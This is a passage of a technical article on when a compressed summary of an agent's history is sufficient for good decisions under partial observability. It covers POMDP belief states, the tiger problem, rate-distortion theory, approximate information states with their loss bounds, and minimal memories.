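# When a compressed state is enough for safe decisions under partial observability

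## What does an agent lose when it sees only part of the world?

An agent faces partial observability when it must act without direct access to the full state of its environment. A robot in an office building cannot see through walls, and a doctor sees symptoms and test results but never the disease itself. Such an agent acts on a summary of its past observations, and any summary short of a complete record leaves something out. Often the omission does no harm, but sometimes it reduces performance by a bounded amount or makes it impossible to guarantee that the agent stays safe. Decision theory, information theory and control theory each help determine which information an agent can drop for a given objective, and how large the resulting loss is. Decision theory comes first here because it defines that loss.

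### The model

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its theory comes from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presents it for artificial intelligence. The paper opens with a robot that has a map of a building, but its wheels sometimes overshoot and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot might be almost certain it is in the northeast corner of a floor but have no idea whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

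In a POMDP the world is in some hidden state $s$. The agent picks an action $a$ and earns a reward with expected value $R(s,a)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s',a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The agent knows $T$, $O$ and $R$ but never sees $s$.

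What it does have at time $t$ is its history, everything it has done and observed so far:

$$h_t = (a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite. It is also equivalent to giving rewards their full weight but ending the run after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The value loss of a policy is the gap between its value and that of the best possible policy.

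Histories grow without limit, so nobody wants to store a rule for each one. The classical remedy is the belief state $b$, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. The agent can update it from one step to the next without going back to the history, in two moves. It first predicts where its action has taken the world:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

Then it corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the states that make the new observation likely:

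$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

Both moves matter. Leaving out the prediction gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change, and *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) acknowledges that an earlier version of its algorithm did this.

A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates the belief update. Four cells lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three blank cells. It moves east and does not see the goal. The move alone would put it in the goal cell with probability 1/3, but the observation rules that cell out, and rescaling the rest leaves probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 on cells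 one, two and four. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of cell four rises to 0.74. Both observations were the same, but the agent now has a fair idea of where it is because it remembered its moves.

The belief is sufficient for expected reward. A summary is sufficient, relative to a stated objective, when acting on it can do as well as acting on the full history. Given the current belief, no further fact about the past tells the agent anything more about the current state, so an agent that maximises expected reward can throw its history away and keep only $b$. The guarantee depends on $T$ and $O$ being right. (The belief is one of a larger family of such summaries, the information states.)

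Keeping an exact belief is often impractical because it needs one number for every hidden state, and a world with thirty yes-or-no features has over a billion states. Planning with beliefs is also hard. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite results that exact solution is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon (at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory) and undecidable over an infinite one. Practical agents therefore use approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes one such method, a particle filter, which replaces the full distribution with a smaller but less exact sample of guessed states.

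### The tiger problem

The best-known POMDP is a toy problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use to show how beliefs turn into actions. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At the start, each arrangement is equally likely. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random again.

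Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief alone and only the correction does any work. Suppose the first report is "left". The new belief that the tiger is on the left is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

Opening the right-hand door now earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.85 and a penalty of 100 with probability 0.15, so its expected reward is $8.5 - 15 = -6.5$. The agent is fairly sure where the tiger is but should still leave both doors closed. A second "left" raises the belief to $0.7225/(0.7225+0.0225) \approx 0.97$, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7.

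| Reports so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | +9.4 |

With one decision left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only when the belief $b$ exceeds 0.90, because $10b - 100(1-b)$ is then greater than $-1$. For an infinite discounted horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a simple policy is best. Starting from even odds, the agent listens until one side has two more reports than the other, then opens the opposite door.

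Much of the history is irrelevant to that rule. Each "left" multiplies the odds on the left by $0.85/0.15$, or about 5.7, and each "right" divides them by the same factor. The reports therefore affect the odds only through the lead, which is the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports. Their order and total number make no difference, so an agent that remembers only the lead loses nothing.

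### Two ways to lose information

An agent can lack information about the world either because its sensors never delivered it or because its own representation discarded it.

We can calculate each in the tiger problem, using the undiscounted average payoff per step over a long run. An agent that could see through the doors would earn 10 at every step. An agent that listens and follows the two-report lead needs about 2.7 listens per door and then wins about 6.7 on average, or roughly 1.1 per step. The drop from 10 to 1.1 is due to bad hearing, and better processing of the same reports would not recover it.

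An agent that hears equally well but remembers only the latest report never gets its belief past 0.85. Every door it opens loses 6.5 on average, so the best it can do is listen forever, at −1 per step. The further drop from 1.1 to −1 comes entirely from the representation, and adding one small counter would avoid it.

This problem, usually called aliasing, occurs when situations that differ in a way that matters get the same representation. Sensors can cause it, as in the row of cells, where three places produce the same observation. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action must do the same thing in every location that looks the same. Such agents tend to get stuck in loops. Acting at random some of the time helps a little, because it gives the agent some chance of taking the right action in each of those locations, but acting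 well requires memory.

An encoder, the map that produces the agent's compressed representation, can alias situations that the sensors distinguished. For example, an encoder that keeps only the most probable state in the tiger problem merges a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left with a belief of 0.97. The agent should listen at 0.85 and open the door at 0.97, but no policy that receives only "probably left" can do both, because the encoder has discarded the agent's measure of its own uncertainty. Merging the histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" is harmless and does not count as aliasing, because left leads by two in both and everything that follows from that lead is the same.

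Keeping the full history does not solve the problem by itself either. Language-model agents usually store their history as a growing text log of actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two logs can imply the same belief but lead the model to different actions because their wording or order differs. Once a log outgrows the model's context window, the agent also has to work from a truncated or summarised version. Chattopadhayay and Halder propose an external module that runs the Bayes update and shows the model only the resulting belief, and they report better returns with it on the tiger problem and on a simulated network attack. The module needs correct values of $T$ and $O$ in advance, which are available in toy problems but not in most real settings. Their claim that no amount of reasoning over raw text recovers what the update gives automatically seems too strong,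 because the belief is a function of the history and, in the tiger problem, can be computed by counting alone.

### Measuring the loss in bits

Payoffs measure what lost information costs in one particular game. Information theory measures the information itself, whatever it is for. Its basic quantity is the entropy of a random variable, the average uncertainty about its value in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

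A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 85% of the time has about 0.61 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Before any listening, the uncertainty about the tiger's position is 1 bit. After one report, 0.61 bits remain, so the report provides 0.39 bits of information about the position. Two reports provide about 0.60 bits, less than twice the information from one, because the second partly duplicates the first.

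The data-processing inequality connects this to memory. Let $S$ be the hidden state, $H$ the history and $M$ whatever the agent computes from the history and keeps. Then

$$I(S;M) \le I(S;H)$$

Processing an agent's history can lose information about the hidden state but can't add any. After two reports, an agent that remembers only the latest one keeps 0.39 of the 0.60 bits, and no later computation can recover the rest. An agent that remembers the lead keeps all 0.60. A memory is as informative about the state as the full history exactly when it preserves everything the history reveals about it. The agent can still gain information by listening again, because a fresh report is new data.

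A more informative report does not always improve the payoff more, though. The first report gives the agent more information than any later one, but it would not improve the payoff if only one decision remained, because the agent should listen at a belief of 0.85, just as it should at 0.50. The second report adds only 0.21 bits on average, but it can make opening a door worthwhile.

### Compression with errors allowed

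Few agents need a perfect copy of anything, so the more useful quantity is the number of bits needed for a copy that is good enough. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, answered this. One first chooses a distortion measure $d(x,\hat x)$, the cost of ending up with $\hat x$ when the truth was $x$. The rate-distortion function is then the smallest rate, in bits per symbol, that keeps the average distortion within a budget $D$:

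$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat x \mid x)\,:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)] \le D} I(X;\hat X)$$

The minimum runs over all ways, including random ones, of turning the source $X$ into the copy $\hat X$. (The information bottleneck, a training objective for learned encoders, has a similar form, with the preservation of bits about a chosen target in place of the distortion budget.)

The simplest case is a stream of fair coin flips in which each wrong bit in the copy counts as a distortion of 1. *Rate Distortion Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) gives a short proof of the minimum rate $R(D)$, the fewest bits per flip the copy must carry if its bits are wrong with probability at most $D$. Each flip has 1 bit of entropy. Given the copy, the only uncertainty left about the original is whether the copy is wrong, and for $D$ up to one half, that uncertainty has an entropy of at most $H(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$.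 The copy must therefore carry at least $1 - H(D)$ bits per flip, and a copy whose errors are independent of its value needs no more, so $R(D) = 1 - H(D)$. At $D = 0.11$, $H(D)$ is almost exactly one half, so tolerating 11% errors cuts the rate from 1 bit to about 0.5. Allowing the first 1% of errors saves 0.08 bits, while going from 10% to 11% saves only 0.03.

This is a limit for long blocks, in which the encoder gathers many flips before sending anything. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, analyzes blocks of two. Compressing two flips into one bit is again a rate of 0.5, and the obvious scheme keeps the first flip and guesses the second. It gets 25% of the bits wrong, and no other code for blocks of two does better at that rate. The excess rate that finite blocks need shrinks roughly in proportion to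 one over the square root of the block length. An agent that has to act at every step often cannot wait for a long block to fill, so $R(D)$ is a lower bound on its rate that it may not reach.

The theory's results depend on the choice of distortion measure $d$, which can be small for a disastrous change and large for a harmless one. Suppose someone who knows where the tiger is sends its position through a code of this kind, at half a bit per game and with 11% errors. Measured by the number of wrong bits, this is an excellent tradeoff. But an agent that opens a door based on the message gets an expected reward of $0.89 \times 10 - 0.11 \times 100 = -2.1$, compared with +10 for the uncompressed message. Cover and Thomas give a similar example from speech, where shifting a recording slightly in time produces a large squared error although a listener hears practically no difference.

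The budget $D$ also limits the average error. Cover and Thomas mention that one might prefer to limit the largest error in a sequence, and add that their theorem does not directly cover that case. Limiting the average is enough for an agent that seeks a high expected reward, provided $d$ reflects its payoffs. But a robot that must never drive down a staircase needs a limit on the largest error, because an encoder can stay well within an average error budget and still make all its mistakes on the rare frames that show a staircase.

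## What must a summary of the past preserve?

Whoever applies rate-distortion theory must choose a distortion measure. For an agent meant to earn a high expected reward over many steps, the choice follows from decision theory. For each action, the summary must determine the expected immediate reward and the probability of each possible next summary. A summary that does both is an information state, and an agent that plans with one can do as well as an agent that plans with its full history.

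### Two definitions

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define the concept in two ways. Write $z_t = \sigma_t(h_t)$ for the summary that a function $\sigma_t$ computes from the history. One definition requires that, for every history and every action,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t]$$

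$$P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The reward condition and the self-prediction condition are both necessary. A summary that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly but carries no information about reward. A summary can also predict reward but fail to predict itself. Suppose a robot reads a door code at one end of a corridor and needs it at the other, and its summary omits the code along the corridor but includes it again at the door. This summary gives the right expected reward at every step, because the code doesn't affect reward until the robot reaches the door. But it fails the self-prediction condition, because halfway down the corridor, the code it will contain at the door can be determined from the history but not from the current summary.

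The other definition keeps the reward condition and replaces self-prediction with two requirements that are often easier to check. The agent must be able to update the summary without going back to the history, and the summary must predict the next observation as well as the history does:

$$z_{t+1} = \varphi_t(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

These two imply self-prediction. The probability that the next summary equals some value $z'$ is the total probability of the observations that lead there:

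$$P(z_{t+1}=z' \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{o\,:\,\varphi_t(z_t,a_t,o)=z'} P(o \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Every term on the right depends on the history only through $z_t$, so the left side does too.

The converse is false, because a summary can predict reward and its own next value without being able to predict the next observation. For example, a robot may work in a room where a television is playing a film that has no effect on its task. A summary that leaves out the film can still predict reward and its own next value, but it cannot predict the next observation, which includes the next frame of the film. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) called the two definitions equivalent in the preprint of the same paper, but the word no longer appears in the published abstract. Their own example, which has the same structure as the television example, shows that predicting observations is a strictly harder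 requirement. This matters in practice because many learned agents use summaries trained to reconstruct or predict camera images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments*, object that such training preserves everything in the image, including details irrelevant to the task.

### Why an information state is enough

The proof works backwards from the last step. Take a run of $T$ steps without discounting. The best expected return from each history satisfies

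$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t=h, a_t=a], \qquad V_t(h) = \max_a Q_t(h,a)$$

with $V_{T+1} = 0$. Here $Q_t(h,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Solving these equations gives an optimal policy, but it takes a separate entry for every history. The same equations written for summaries need far fewer entries when the summary takes few values:

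$$\bar Q_t(z,a) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid z_t=z, a_t=a], \qquad \bar V_t(z) = \max_a \bar Q_t(z,a)$$

The claim is that $Q_t(h,a) = \bar Q_t(\sigma_t(h),a)$ for every history and action. After the last step both values are zero, so they agree. Now assume that $V_{t+1}$ and $\bar V_{t+1}$ agree on every history, and write $z$ for $\sigma_t(h)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} Q_t(h,a) &= \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h,a] + \mathbb{E}[\bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid h,a] \\ &= \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z,a] + \mathbb{E}[\bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid z,a] = \bar Q_t(z,a) \end{aligned}$$

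The second line follows from the first by applying the reward condition to the reward term and self-prediction to the future-value term. Since the two functions agree for every action, their maxima also agree, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step back to the start. An action that is best for the summary is therefore best for the history. The proof covers both definitions because the observation-predicting definition implies self-prediction.

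An infinite discounted run has no last step from which to work backward, so Subramanian and colleagues cut the run off at step $T$ and bound the reward lost. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps is worth at most $0.9^{50} \times 10 \approx 0.05$, and this remainder approaches zero as $T$ grows. The argument also requires the summary's expected reward function and transition probabilities to be the same at every step.

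The proof treats the world as a box that takes in actions and gives out observations and rewards. It does not use a hidden state, so it also covers agents that have no model of what is inside the box. It shows that holding an information state is enough, but not that a capable agent must hold one.

### The belief is one information state among several

The belief state, updated by Bayes' rule, meets the observation-predicting definition. The full history trivially meets it too. Subramanian and colleagues list many other examples from the control literature, several of them much smaller than the belief.

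| Problem | An information state |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state | The current state |
| The agent sees the full state, but several steps late | The last state seen and the actions taken since |
| Position on a line, with dynamics and rewards symmetric around zero | The distance from zero, without the sign |
| Linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs | The mean of the belief |
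| A machine that wears out unseen between inspections | Its condition after the last inspection or repair, and the time since |

In the linear case, the belief has a mean and a spread. The agent need not store the spread, because the spread follows a schedule that does not depend on the observations.

In the machine example, the pair in the table has a different advantage. An agent can keep track of it with only a record of the last inspection and a clock, whereas computing a belief about the machine's current condition requires knowing how fast the machine wears. An agent that doesn't know the wear rates or repair costs can therefore use this pair to learn by trial and error when to inspect. Some information states, unlike the belief, can be computed without a correct model.

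In the tiger problem, the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports since the agent last opened a door is an information state. It determines the probability that the tiger is behind each door, and therefore the expected payoff of opening each door and the probability that the next report will be "left". The agent adds 1 after a "left" report, subtracts 1 after a "right" report, and resets the count to zero after opening a door. Two histories give the same count exactly when they give the same belief, but the count is a whole number that the agent can maintain without knowing any probabilities.

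An agent that follows the optimal two-report policy from even odds only ever meets five values of the lead:

| Lead | Action | Next lead after "left" | Next lead after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | open the left-hand door | 0 (new game) | 0 (new game) |
| −1 | listen | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | listen | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | listen | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | open the right-hand door | 0 (new game) | 0 (new game) |

Although the belief can take infinitely many values in this problem, a memory with five values is enough to carry out the optimal policy.

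The lead is no longer enough if the agent does not know how accurate its hearing is. Ten "left" reports and eight "right" reports give the same lead as two "left" reports alone, but so much disagreement suggests that the reports are barely better than chance. The agent would have to keep both counts, including those from earlier games.

*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) gives definitions that separate these cases. A Bellman-sufficient state determines, separately for each environment the agent might be in, which actions are available, the probabilities of the next observation, the loss and the state's own next value. In the tiger problem with unknown hearing, each possible accuracy is one environment, and the lead meets this definition in all of them. The definition doesn't require the state to track what the agent has learned about the accuracy. Xu adds that requirement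 only when the analysis needs it, for a quantity that the analyst chooses, such as the whole environment or just the identity of the best action.

Xu also notes that such a state need not be unique or minimal, and connects compression to information monotonicity. By the data-processing inequality, a state cannot carry more information about the environment than the history does, but it can carry far less and still be Bellman-sufficient. For example, after one "left" and one "right", the lead is back at zero and no longer shows that the two reports disagreed. An agent that already knows how accurate its reports are does not need that information.

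### Predictions in place of hidden states

The belief describes things that the agent never sees, which makes it hard to learn from experience. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed an alternative, the predictive state representation, which describes the past entirely through predictions about future observations. Each prediction is for a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and a sequence of observations that might result. The prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions, given the history.

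There are infinitely many tests, but an agent does not need to store a prediction for each. As *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) explains, practical versions typically choose a finite set of core tests. With $n$ hidden states, $n$ core tests are always enough. To see why, let $u_q(s)$ be the probability that test $q$ succeeds when the world starts in state $s$. The prediction for $q$ after history $h$ is then

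$$p(q \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\, u_q(s)$$

Each test corresponds to a list of $n$ numbers, and at most $n$ such lists can be linearly independent. Once the agent has the predictions for a maximal independent set of tests, the prediction for any other test is a fixed weighted sum of those predictions.

The agent can also update the predictions without reference to hidden states. After it takes action $a$ and sees $o$, the new prediction for test $q$ is

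$$p(q \mid h,a,o) = \frac{p(aoq \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)}$$

where $aoq$ is the longer test that starts with $a$ and $o$ and continues with $q$. Both quantities on the right are predictions of tests, so the agent can compute them from the core predictions it already has.

In the tiger problem, a single prediction can replace the belief. The test is "listen and hear left". If $b$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the prediction is $0.85b + 0.15(1-b) = 0.15 + 0.7b$. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.745 after one "left" report and reaches about 0.83 after two. The update also gives 0.745 after one report, since the probability of hearing "left" twice in a row before any listening is 0.3725, and $0.3725/0.5 = 0.745$. The agent can use this prediction to decide when to open a door and which one to open, without representing the tiger.

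An agent can check the predictions in a predictive state representation against what it later observes, but it cannot check a belief against a state it never sees. Subramanian and colleagues note that these representations therefore suit agents that must learn about their environment from data. But they also point out that the representations predict observations and do not necessarily predict rewards. Suppose that flipping a switch doubles all later rewards but changes nothing the agent can observe. The predictions are the same before and after the flip, so the representation treats the two situations as one. An agent can avoid this by counting the reward as part of the observation, provided that it receives the reward signal while acting.

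### The smallest summary

Tests also define the smallest summary. Two histories are equivalent if every test has the same prediction after both, and the summary is the group of equivalent histories that contains the current one. *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) proves that this is the coarsest summary that still predicts every test exactly.

*Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) proves this for a summary that must be enough to compute both the predictions and the answer to a fixed question about the history. Two histories with the same summary must have the same predictions and the same answer, which makes them equivalent. A sufficient summary can therefore merge only equivalent histories, though it may still distinguish between some of them.

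The same work shows that experiments cannot always determine the correct answer to a question. Suppose histories A and B lead to the same probabilities in every future experiment, but the correct answers to the question differ. Suppose also that a procedure may answer wrongly at most 5% of the time and abstain at most 10% of the time. After A, it must give A's answer at least 85% of the time. After B, that answer is wrong, so the procedure can give it at most 5% of the time. But everything the procedure could observe has the same distribution in both cases, so its answers must have the same distribution too. No procedure can therefore meet these limits, however long it experiments. If an agent's summary has merged A and B, only the stored history can separate them again.

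Most decisions don't require predicting every test, though. Two histories that end on different frames of the television film are not equivalent, because different frames will follow, but the robot should do the same thing after both. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues start from the policy instead. They model the agent's memory as an information transition system, which consists of a set of memory values, a starting value and a rule that gives the next value from the current one and the latest input. Grouping the values of a large memory gives a working smaller memory exactly when the grouping is consistent, meaning that any given input sends all the values in a group to the same next group.

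One can find the smallest memory for a given policy by grouping histories according to the action the policy takes after them, then splitting the groups until each observation sends all the histories in a group to the same next group. The tiger policy starts with three groups, for listening, opening the left-hand door and opening the right-hand door. The listening group contains leads of −1, 0 and 1. A "left" report sends a lead of 1 to the group for opening the right-hand door but keeps the other two in the listening group, so the lead of 1 needs its own group. By symmetry, so does −1. This gives five groups that the agent cannot merge, so the table of five leads above is the smallest machine in which the memory value alone determines the action. Sakcak and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a smallest system for a given policy exists and is unique.

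A memory can be good enough to carry out a policy without being good enough to work that policy out. An agent can follow the two-report rule with the five-value memory, but it can't use that memory to decide whether waiting for a third matching report is worthwhile, because none of the five values represents a lead of three. An information state, as Subramanian and colleagues define it, has to support planning, so it must let the agent predict the consequences of every action correctly, including actions that the best policy never takes.

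Another way to get a smaller summary is to limit the tests. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) adapts a classical theorem about automata. The original theorem groups strings that no continuation distinguishes, and these groups become the states of the smallest automaton for the language. Nixon groups histories in a POMDP in a similar way, but tests them only with a fixed family of probes, such as a set of finite-state controllers. Two histories of the same length belong together if no probe distinguishes them. The groups form the states of a smaller model with a finite horizon. When the match is exact, all members of a group give the same probabilities for the next observation, so any member can represent the group.

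The result depends on the choice of probes. Suppose each probe can only repeat a single action, and two histories differ only in how a lock responds to pressing A and then B. Repeating either action alone reveals no difference, so the quotient merges the histories. An agent that can press A and then B might need to tell them apart. Nixon's construction therefore gives a summary suited to a specified class of agents, and it may omit distinctions that a more capable agent needs.

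### When the summary is only nearly right

A summary learned from data will rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. The central result of Subramanian and colleagues is that a summary that nearly satisfies them leads to nearly optimal decisions. The agent has a reward model $\hat r(z,a)$ and a model $\hat P(\cdot \mid z,a)$ of how the summary changes. The summary is an approximate information state with reward error $\varepsilon$ and prediction error $\delta$ if, for every history and every action,

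$$\left|\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t,a_t] - \hat r(z_t,a_t)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

$$d\big(P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t,a_t),\ \hat P(\cdot \mid z_t,a_t)\big) \le \delta$$

The distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values of any function in a chosen class. If the class contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, $d$ is the total variation distance, which here equals the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If it contains all functions with slope at most 1, $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, under which confusing two nearby summaries counts for less than confusing two distant ones.

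Suppose the agent plans as if its models were exact and obtains the values $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$. An error in predicting the next summary matters only if it changes the expected value of $\hat V$, and that change is at most $\rho\delta$, where the constant $\rho$ measures how sensitive $\hat V$ is to the summary. For the Wasserstein distance, $\rho$ is the steepest slope of $\hat V$. For total variation, it is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\hat V$.

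Now let $\alpha$ be the largest gap between $Q$ and $\hat Q$ over all histories and actions. The gap has three sources. The reward model contributes at most $\varepsilon$. The wrong prediction of the next summary contributes at most $\gamma\rho\delta$, and the error in the values from the next step onwards contributes at most $\gamma\alpha$. So $\alpha \le \varepsilon + \gamma\rho\delta + \gamma\alpha$, which rearranges to

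$$\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\rho\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This bounds the error in the agent's estimate of the best achievable value. The same argument, applied to the policy that the agent actually follows, shows that the policy's true value is also within this bound of the estimate. The loss is therefore at most twice as large:

$$V - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma\rho\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

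If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. With a reward error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a prediction error of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\rho = 10$, the value estimate is off by at most $(0.05 + 0.09)/0.1 = 1.4$, and the policy loses at most 2.8 out of 10. The prediction error accounts for 1.8 of this, even though $\delta$ is five times smaller than $\varepsilon$. A reward error of 0.0025 and a prediction error of about 0.0003 would guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

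For longer horizons the guarantee gets worse, because the value of being in one situation rather than another accumulates over more steps. With total variation, $\rho$ can be as large as half the range of possible returns. Keeping $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ gives:

| Discount | Highest possible return | Largest $\rho$ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
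| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 109 |

In the last row, the bound is larger than the highest possible return and guarantees nothing.

Earlier bounds were even weaker. One way to approximate a belief is to round its probabilities to a grid. With two hidden states, rounding to the nearest hundredth changes the two probabilities by at most 0.01 in total. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, a 2019 bound by François-Lavet and colleagues limits the resulting loss to 20, twice the highest possible return. The bound by Subramanian and colleagues is 5.6 for the same case. Rounding also becomes less practical as the number of states grows, because the same accuracy requires a finer grid. With a thousand hidden states, the steps must be about one fifty-thousandth.

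When an agent compresses each camera image before it forms a summary, one has to measure both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ against the original history to count what the encoder discards. Subramanian and colleagues treat the compressed images as the observations of a new system and apply the same bound. If one measures the errors against the history of compressed images, the bound compares the agent only with the best policy that sees those images. If an encoder turned every image black, a summary that recorded only the agent's own actions would then have zero error, because the black images add no information.

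### How loose the bound is

Yang and colleagues tested how well the conditions track actual performance. Their summary, called a discrete approximate information state (DAIS), takes one of a small set of values. There are two ways to compute the next summary from the current belief. One updates the belief by Bayes' rule and then discretizes it. The other discretizes the current belief and then applies a learned transition table. Training reduces both the error in predicted reward and the mismatch between the two results.

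For problems with finitely many beliefs, Yang and colleagues turned this training task into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it to its global optimum. They then computed the best policy for the resulting discrete model exactly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, poor results can come from a bad summary, incomplete training or a bad search for a policy, but solving both problems exactly rules out the last two. One of their examples is a maze with 11 cells and only 7 distinct observations, in which an agent looks for cheese.

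They found the bounds relatively loose in three environments, including one in which a robot manipulates a pile of objects using camera images. A better fit to the conditions did not guarantee better control, and discrete models could still yield optimal or nearly optimal control. They conclude that the conditions are sufficient for good control but not necessary.

The bound is loose partly because the distance $d$ allows for the worst function in a whole class, while only $\hat V$ affects the agent's decisions. Subramanian and colleagues give a tighter version that uses the error in the expected value of $\hat V$ directly. The training objective of Yang and colleagues also differs from the bound, because it sums squared errors over all beliefs while the bound depends on the largest error, so a change that lowers the sum can raise the maximum.

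The bound also covers every possible history, including those that a sensible agent would never produce. The five-value memory for the tiger problem is an extreme case. Suppose that the counter stops at 2 and −2, so that further reports on the same side leave it unchanged. After a hundred "right" reports and then four "left" reports, the counter would be at 2 but the true lead would be −96. The tiger would almost certainly be behind the right-hand door, so opening it would have an expected payoff close to −100. After a hundred "left" reports, the counter would also be at 2, but opening the same door would have an expected payoff close to +10. Both histories have the same counter value and so must share one prediction, which is wrong by about 55 or more for at least one of them. Therefore $\varepsilon$ is at least 55, and the bound on the loss is at least $110/(1-\gamma)$, the entire range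 of possible returns.

The actual loss is zero. The agent opens a door as soon as the counter reaches 2, so it never collects a hundred reports. If its models fit the five leads it meets, planning with them gives the optimal two-report policy. A large bound is therefore weak evidence against a summary. A small bound would be a strong guarantee but is hard to establish from data, because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are maxima over all histories and a data set contains only some of them.

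All these bounds concern expected reward. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) gives a version for limiting the worst possible cost, with sets of possible outcomes in place of probabilities. For each history and action, the error is the Hausdorff distance between the set of pairs of immediate cost and next summary that are possible given the full history and the set possible given only the summary. This is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. As in the expected-reward case, a small error implies a bounded loss of performance, measured here by worst-case cost.

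The same summary can have a small error in the expected-cost version and a large error in the worst-case version. Suppose that after history A an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 100, and that after history B the same action never costs anything. The expected costs differ by 0.1, so a summary can merge A and B with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. In the worst-case version, the merged summary allows costs of 0 and 100 while history B allows only 0, so the error is 100.

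## Which variables can be dropped at no cost?

An information state must support good decisions, but a designer can't tell directly from its definition which of an agent's many observations to leave out. The choice is simple when the agent has only one decision to make.

### One decision

Suppose an agent observes two variables, $X$ and $Y$, then picks an action $a$ and pays a cost $c(X,a)$ that does not depend on $Y$. Blackwell's principle of irrelevant information says that the agent can ignore $Y$. David Blackwell published it in 1964 in a paper of three pages, and Mahajan (2014), in *Markov Decision Processes*, gives a short proof for variables with finitely many values. For each $x$, let $g^*(x)$ be an action with the lowest cost. Any other rule $g$, even one that uses both observations, then satisfies

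$$c(x, g^*(x)) \le c(x, g(x,y)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y$$

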